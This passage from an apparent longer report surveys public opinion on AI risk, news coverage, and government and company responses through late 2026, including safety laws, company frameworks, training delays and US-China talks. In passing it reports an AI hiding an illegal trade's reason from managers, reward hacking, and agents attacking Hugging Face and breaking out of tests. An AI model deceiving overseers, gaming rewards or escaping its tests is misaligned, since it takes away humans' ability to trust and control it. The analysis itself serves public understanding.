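Pew's later, larger comparison, reported in 2025, surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts working in the United States. It found that 51 per cent of the public but only 15 per cent of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI. Among the public, 64 per cent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 39 per cent of the experts. Yet more than half of each group feared that the government would regulate AI too little rather than too much.

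It is hard to say which group is right. The experts know more about how the systems work, but many of them earn their living from AI, and knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone good at predicting unemployment. Gruetzemacher and colleagues leave open whether the experts were complacent or the voters alarmist. Either way, the experts' calm is a weak argument against regulation, because most of those in Pew's comparison worried that there would be too little of it.

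### What the newspapers covered

In 2017 Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz published a study of thirty years of AI coverage in the *New York Times*, for which they paid people online to judge paragraphs that mentioned AI. Coverage had increased sharply since 2009 and was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. But worries about ethics, jobs and losing control of AI had grown in the most recent years. So when Zuckerberg complained of doomsday talk, there was more of it than before, though at least one major newspaper's coverage was still more hopeful than pessimistic.

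*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined which AI harms the news covered, using 31,252 articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify the harms and sort them into seven groups. The most common group was social, economic and environmental harm, such as lost jobs. Among American outlets, those on the left wrote most about these harms, while those on the right wrote most about misuse of AI by criminals and others.

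This is some evidence against the idea that extinction crowds everything else out of the news, even in the years when the warnings were most prominent. However, the researchers could collect only articles that were free to read, so they missed much of what paywalled newspapers published. They also counted a front-page story about extinction the same as a short item about layoffs.

### Which warnings move people

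In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that talk of extinction has failed to mobilise the public. They tested messages about different dangers on 1,063 people. Those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

They offer three psychological reasons: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to things that relate to their own lives. They also note that few people searched for "AI extinction" even after the 2023 statement, and that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots.

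Nuclear war is an obvious counterexample to the psychological argument, since fear of it led millions of people to march. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that those campaigners remembered the Second World War and had seen pictures of Hiroshima. That is plausible, but it also suggests that people can face the idea of mass death once they have something concrete to picture.

Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk. Another works for a campaigning agency, and the fourth works for a think tank. They believe AI poses an existential danger, so they had no motive to find that messages about it work badly. But they were looking for a way to mobilise people, and a message test measures what people say just after reading something, not whether they later write to a legislator.

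Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found that headlines about extinction made people more worried about it. The result above is compatible with that finding, since people can become more worried without doing anything. The result may also be out of date. In September 2026 the warnings came from people inside the leading companies, one of whom had just resigned. Some 69 per cent of Americans said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown, and 55 per cent thought slowing down would be a good thing. Nobody has tested whether a warning from an insider mobilises people better than one from a campaigner.

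Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children to build demand for rules that would also reduce the larger risks. This could backfire, because people who march about jobs will want laws about jobs, such as retraining schemes, which do nothing to keep an AI system under control. If campaigners care mainly about extinction but talk about children because that message tests better, they will also look dishonest when people notice.

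It would be more honest to describe concrete events that are part of the larger danger. In the October poll, 73 per cent of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computers, more than twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. OpenAI's agents had more or less done this kind of hacking in July, when they attacked Hugging Face. Someone who fears losing control of AI can describe that attack accurately, explain why stronger agents would be harder to stop, and ask for a particular measure. Quinnipiac found 86 per cent support for independent safety standards, so most people already support the remedy and need only a reason to care about it soon.

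A warning can also serve purposes other than mobilising the public. Musk talked about existential risk to a room of governors, and John Hickenlooper kept thinking about it afterwards. A message that does badly with 1,063 members of the public may still persuade the few dozen officials who could set up an agency.

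## What governments and companies have done, and whether it is enough

Most Americans want stricter rules for AI, but few vote on the subject, so governments and companies have been fairly free to decide how much to do. In 2017 they did almost nothing specifically about advanced AI. No government had staff who tested the most capable models, no law covered those models, and no company had published conditions under which it would stop building one. By December 2026 there were testing institutes, laws and published conditions, and people disagreed about whether these were strong enough and would take effect in time.

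### Money and people

Sebastian Farquhar of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, estimated that organisations working on AI safety would spend about $9 million in 2017. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people were working directly on preventing an AI catastrophe in 2022. Stephen McAleese counted about 1,100 in 2025, including about 600 who did technical research. These counts are rough because people disagree about what qualifies as safety work, but the field has clearly grown fast from a very small start.

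Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-funded government body of its kind. It has more than 100 technical staff and £400 million to last until the end of the decade. Anthropic alone plans to spend roughly a thousand times that amount on data centres and chips, though testing a model costs far less than building one, so the two sums need not match. The American institute started with much less, receiving up to $10 million from Congress in 2024. In 2025 Donald Trump's administration removed the word "safety" from its name.

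It is fairer to compare what a company spends on safety with what it spends on making its models more capable. Geoffrey Hinton suggested in 2025 that AI companies should devote about a third of their computing power to safety. Anthropic's own figure in July 2026 was about 6 per cent of its research computing. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power at the time to a team working on how to control superintelligence. It dissolved the team within a year, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised share.

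Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also recently moved several dozen technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. Together, these employees would equal perhaps a quarter of the number of technical researchers McAleese counted worldwide in 2025, although some of these employees may be working on security rather than alignment.

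### From Bletchley to Manchester

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also agreed to support a scientific report on AI risks, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made an unenforceable promise to define intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels.

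Interest in catastrophic risk then declined. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration. India held an AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The agenda had broadened to include investment, jobs and access to the technology, which someone who shared Calo's concerns might have considered an improvement.

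Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister since July 2026, has tried to bring back the original subject. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He was relying on a letter from the AI Security Institute, whose staff thought, though with high uncertainty, that AI could outpace people's ability to oversee it. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

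Burnham wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on a "Manchester Compact". IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists its four safeguards:

- People stay in control of AI systems and can intervene when something goes wrong.
- Developers disclose risks and report incidents.
- Independent experts assess how well companies manage the risks.
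- The public benefits, for instance through science and medicine.

He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The institute is due to propose technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December.

There are large obstacles. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead but needs the United States and China on board. Burnham will probably avoid any substantial move in Miami and begin private talks instead, according to a Politico analysis summarised by the Greek news site Enikos. One official described the plan as almost a "coalition of the willing". Despite pressure from Parliament, the government is putting international agreement ahead of a domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

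The British institute is quite close to the information-gathering agency that Musk asked the governors for in 2017. But it relies on companies' permission to test their models, and Burnham has offered them its help without any power to make them accept it. Its staff have done their job by telling the government that they see a serious danger. The government heard this and scheduled an agreement for the following November, so it evidently thinks it cannot do much alone. That is partly true, because most frontier developers are American, but it doesn't explain why Britain can't require companies that sell AI there to let the institute test their models.

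### Laws with penalties

Binding rules for the most capable models now exist in Europe and in some American states:

| Law | When it applies | Main duties of frontier developers | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
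| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish safety plans, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The European penalties are the only ones likely to worry a large company. A fine of 3 per cent of annual revenue would be $1.5 billion for a developer with revenue of $50 billion, and the European Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. A fine of a million dollars is trivial to a firm that has just raised $81.3 billion, though a public finding that it broke its own safety rules might hurt it more.

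The EU has delayed part of its AI law. The *National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, would now start in December 2027 and August 2028. The delay affects protection against present harms, while the Commission's powers over the most capable models took effect on time. This is roughly the outcome Calo feared, but the main causes were complaints from industry and missing technical standards, not concern about extinction. American states have continued to regulate such uses. Since January 2026, for example, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate.

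SB 53 legally requires a developer that publishes a safety framework to follow it, but lets the developer decide how strict the framework is. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy the law and kept its own policy alongside it. He thinks a company could satisfy such requirements without becoming safer.

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. In 2025 some Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. That December Trump ordered government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and their leaders have joined the calls for a bill, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Trump could veto it, though, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds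 of each chamber, which would require many Republican votes.

Washington instead has the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI.) The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and nobody can sue a company for breaking it. But an outside auditor is more than any of the six had agreed to in 2017, and the accord sets a public standard that journalists and shareholders can hold them to.

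### Promises that companies can take back

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first detailed policy that tied safety measures to what a model can do. For example, if tests showed that a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to add certain protections before going further. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within eight months. These policies resemble what Grace recommended in place of a fire alarm, because each company chooses its thresholds and responses in advance.

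But a company can change the policy when it becomes inconvenient. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

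There is a real argument for this change. A company that leads by three months and delays for six weeks slows the frontier by six weeks. If it delays for five months, it slows the frontier by only three months, because a rival then overtakes it. A company that is already behind doesn't slow the frontier at all by stopping. But stopping still keeps it from building a dangerous model itself, which was the point of the original pledge. And if every developer stops only when it has a comfortable lead, nobody stops in a close race. Musk described this problem to the governors, and Anthropic's revised policy shows that even a company with unusually strong fears isn't exempt from it.

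The Future of Life Institute regularly asks a panel of outside experts to grade AI companies on safety. In December 2025 the panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and five other companies a D or lower. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of superintelligent systems. The institute is not a neutral judge, and the panel could grade only what companies disclose. Even so, the low marks for planning are hard to dispute, because no company claims to know how to control a superintelligence.

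### What companies have given up

The pauses that followed the break-ins of summer 2026 were the first large sacrifices. On 30 November Anthropic announced another. It had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Dario Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

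Whether it is substantial depends on the comparison. METR has measured time horizons doubling about every four months, so six weeks is about a third of a doubling. The loss of progress is probably less than that, because smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. Anthropic also released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier the same month, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Anthropic has since put further general releases on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse.

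Anthropic is also trying out a rule aimed directly at AI that builds AI. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its researchers may not use that model to make future models more capable, though they may use it for safety and security work. The wait is meant to give people time to find out what a new model is like before it helps design its successor. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier developer. Anthropic's own wait is much shorter, as one would expect from a company that thinks its rivals will keep going.

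It isn't clear that rivals will follow. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals. These releases don't prove that Google refused to slow down, since a company can release finished models while slowing the training of new ones, but they give no sign that Google was making way for Anthropic.

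### Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), are almost identical, except that the White House wrote "SI" where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI".

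Scott Bessent, Trump's treasury secretary, explained the aims on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings, and warned against illusions about how far their interests coincide. Bessent was discussing superintelligence with Beijing nine years after Steven Mnuchin, then treasury secretary, said that AI taking jobs wasn't on his radar screen.

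Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that, on the same visit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. Three days before the meeting, the US government restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected.

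The most concrete result is a reported agreement on military AI. Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This would be broader than Joe Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement, which said only that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But it rests on Bessent's account. Xinhua, China's official news agency, reported that Xi called for human control of AI in general, according to Rediff.

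An incident channel is useful in a crisis and easy to set up, and each side can keep it open without trusting the other. But it doesn't limit what either country builds. Any agreement to slow down would also need a way for each country to check how the other trains its models, and none exists yet.

### "We must slow the pace"

The most influential claim of under-reaction in 2026 came from Amodei, the head of a frontier developer. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. (His essay links to an open letter of the same name.) He had changed his mind since the spring because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought the attack could have been a catastrophe if the agents had been more capable.

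He proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as its own employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Second, developers in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

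Amodei does not think people under-reacted all along. He argued that the pause the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He said researchers would have had nothing useful to study, and compared studying those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

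Researchers already had some relevant behaviour to study in 2023. In November that year, the British organisation Apollo Research put GPT-4 in charge of simulated share trading and found that it sometimes traded on an illegal tip and then hid the reason from its managers. Researchers could also have spent longer on reward hacking, which was already a well-known problem and which reappeared in the attack on Hugging Face. Laws and treaties, meanwhile, take years whatever the models can do. Amodei complained in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that politics moves as slowly as Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree. If so, governments should have started before there was much to study.

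In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for a federal law. The changes he wants go well beyond existing American rules:

- Companies would assess a model's risks when they start to train it and when they start to use it internally, not just when they release it.
- A government agency, or testers it approves, would examine frontier models, and officials could block a model's release, its training or its use inside the company.
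- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier developer.
- The waiting period would apply before a much more capable model could help to improve the next one, and officials could extend it.
- Models above a given level of ability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security.

States could still pass stricter laws, and a company that obeyed the rules could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

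On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also thought it imperative to keep building smarter AI. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had asked for common measurements and incident reports across countries.

Zvi thinks this is still far too little. He welcomed the proposals on liability and state laws, but he doubts that careful management and moderate caution alone can make AI safe. He finds no explanation in Amodei's essay of why Anthropic believes they can, or how the company would notice if they couldn't. He also thinks the promise about evaluators has already weakened. Companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. If he is right, the first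 of the new voluntary promises to be tested has weakened, as several older ones did, although some access is much better than none.

Zvi also asked whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if every country and company joined it. Amodei opposes stopping because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the world would lose great benefits, and he believes safe development is possible. A worldwide pause would remove the first reason, so Amodei's answer would show how much of his opposition comes from concern about rivals rather than about losing the benefits.

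### The wrong response

Trump rejected Amodei's appeal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. After the September summit, he said that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

He can hold this position without thinking AI is safe. Suppose a slowdown would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by two percentage points but raise the chance that China gets ahead by ten. The slowdown is worth it only if the catastrophe would be more than five times as bad as China getting ahead. Someone who takes "catastrophe" to mean human extinction will easily accept the slowdown on those terms, but someone who has in mind a very damaging accident, and who would see losing to China as a historic defeat, may reasonably reject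 it.

Amodei agrees that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, but he disputes the ten points, arguing that tighter chip controls would preserve the American lead during a slowdown. In September he hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research, but in November, according to Freedom Bunker, he wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A slowdown of a year or more would therefore use up the whole lead unless China also slowed down or the chip controls held it back considerably.

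The Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, quoted by Alberto, attacked the essay from the other direction, calling it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Beijing has some reason for suspicion, since Amodei proposes cooperating with China while denying it chips. He may be right about both, but Beijing has little incentive to agree to stay behind.

Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a company that makes AI videos, complaining that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also thinks large companies will write the rules and keep newcomers out. His first complaint is a good one, because an agency that can block a model's training will have great power over a major industry. Any bill should provide for appeals and for courts to review the agency's decisions. Mynavi News reports that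 Amodei wants clear procedures for blocking a model, which would partly address this concern.

The second complaint applies less to these proposals. They cover only companies at or near the frontier, and the waiting period would set the leading company back the most. A company seeking protection would normally ask for a single federal rule that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits, and Amodei argues against both. The risk of capture would grow if Congress later extended the same requirements to small developers.

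Commercial interests may also limit the industry's support for Amodei. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Altman and Musk had endorsed the idea of pacing but not the whole plan, and that Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its work.

### About right?

Few people argue outright that the response has been about the right size, but several positions imply it. Bessent, for example, presents competition combined with testing and an incident channel as a sensible way to manage the risk. Zuckerberg thinks companies can look after their own models without slowing down together. Narayanan and Kapoor would spend more on securing hospitals and power grids, but they see no need to slow AI in general.

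Supporters of this view can point out that ten years ago there were no AI safety institutes, no frontier AI laws and no practice of holding models back. Each appeared within a few years of the AI systems that made it seem necessary. When agents broke out of their tests, companies stopped training within weeks, even though no one had died. If AI spreads slowly and its failures grow gradually, a competent society would learn by responding to problems as they appear.

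The weakness in this record is that the strongest actions were voluntary and came after an incident. OpenAI did not stop its tests when its own security system raised an alert in June, and Anthropic removed its pledge to pause five months before the attack on Hugging Face. Companies seem willing to make sacrifices soon after a failure, but nobody knows whether they would do so before a danger has caused an embarrassing failure. People like Russell fear a danger that comes without a small failure first.

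### Whether there is time

Amodei knows that laws are slow. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should agree in the meantime on voluntary standards that evaluators can check. That makes sense as a stopgap, and it could help a later law because officials would inherit working inspection methods. But it means that safety outside Europe will depend mainly on companies' promises for the next year or so.

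When measures take effect matters more than how many there are. In September 2026 Amodei thought a swarm of agents able to take over the internet might be six to twelve months away, or between March and September 2027. Lifland and his colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027 if nobody slows down. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, before either date. The Manchester summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, and countries would still need to pass laws to carry out any agreement reached there. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the summit, and wants the work to begin immediately.

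If those forecasts are right, governments are late, and the companies' delays of a few weeks are too short to compensate. The Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast for AGI is 2050. On that timeline, an international agreement in 2027 would come more than twenty years before AGI, and the same summit would look like an unusually early precaution.
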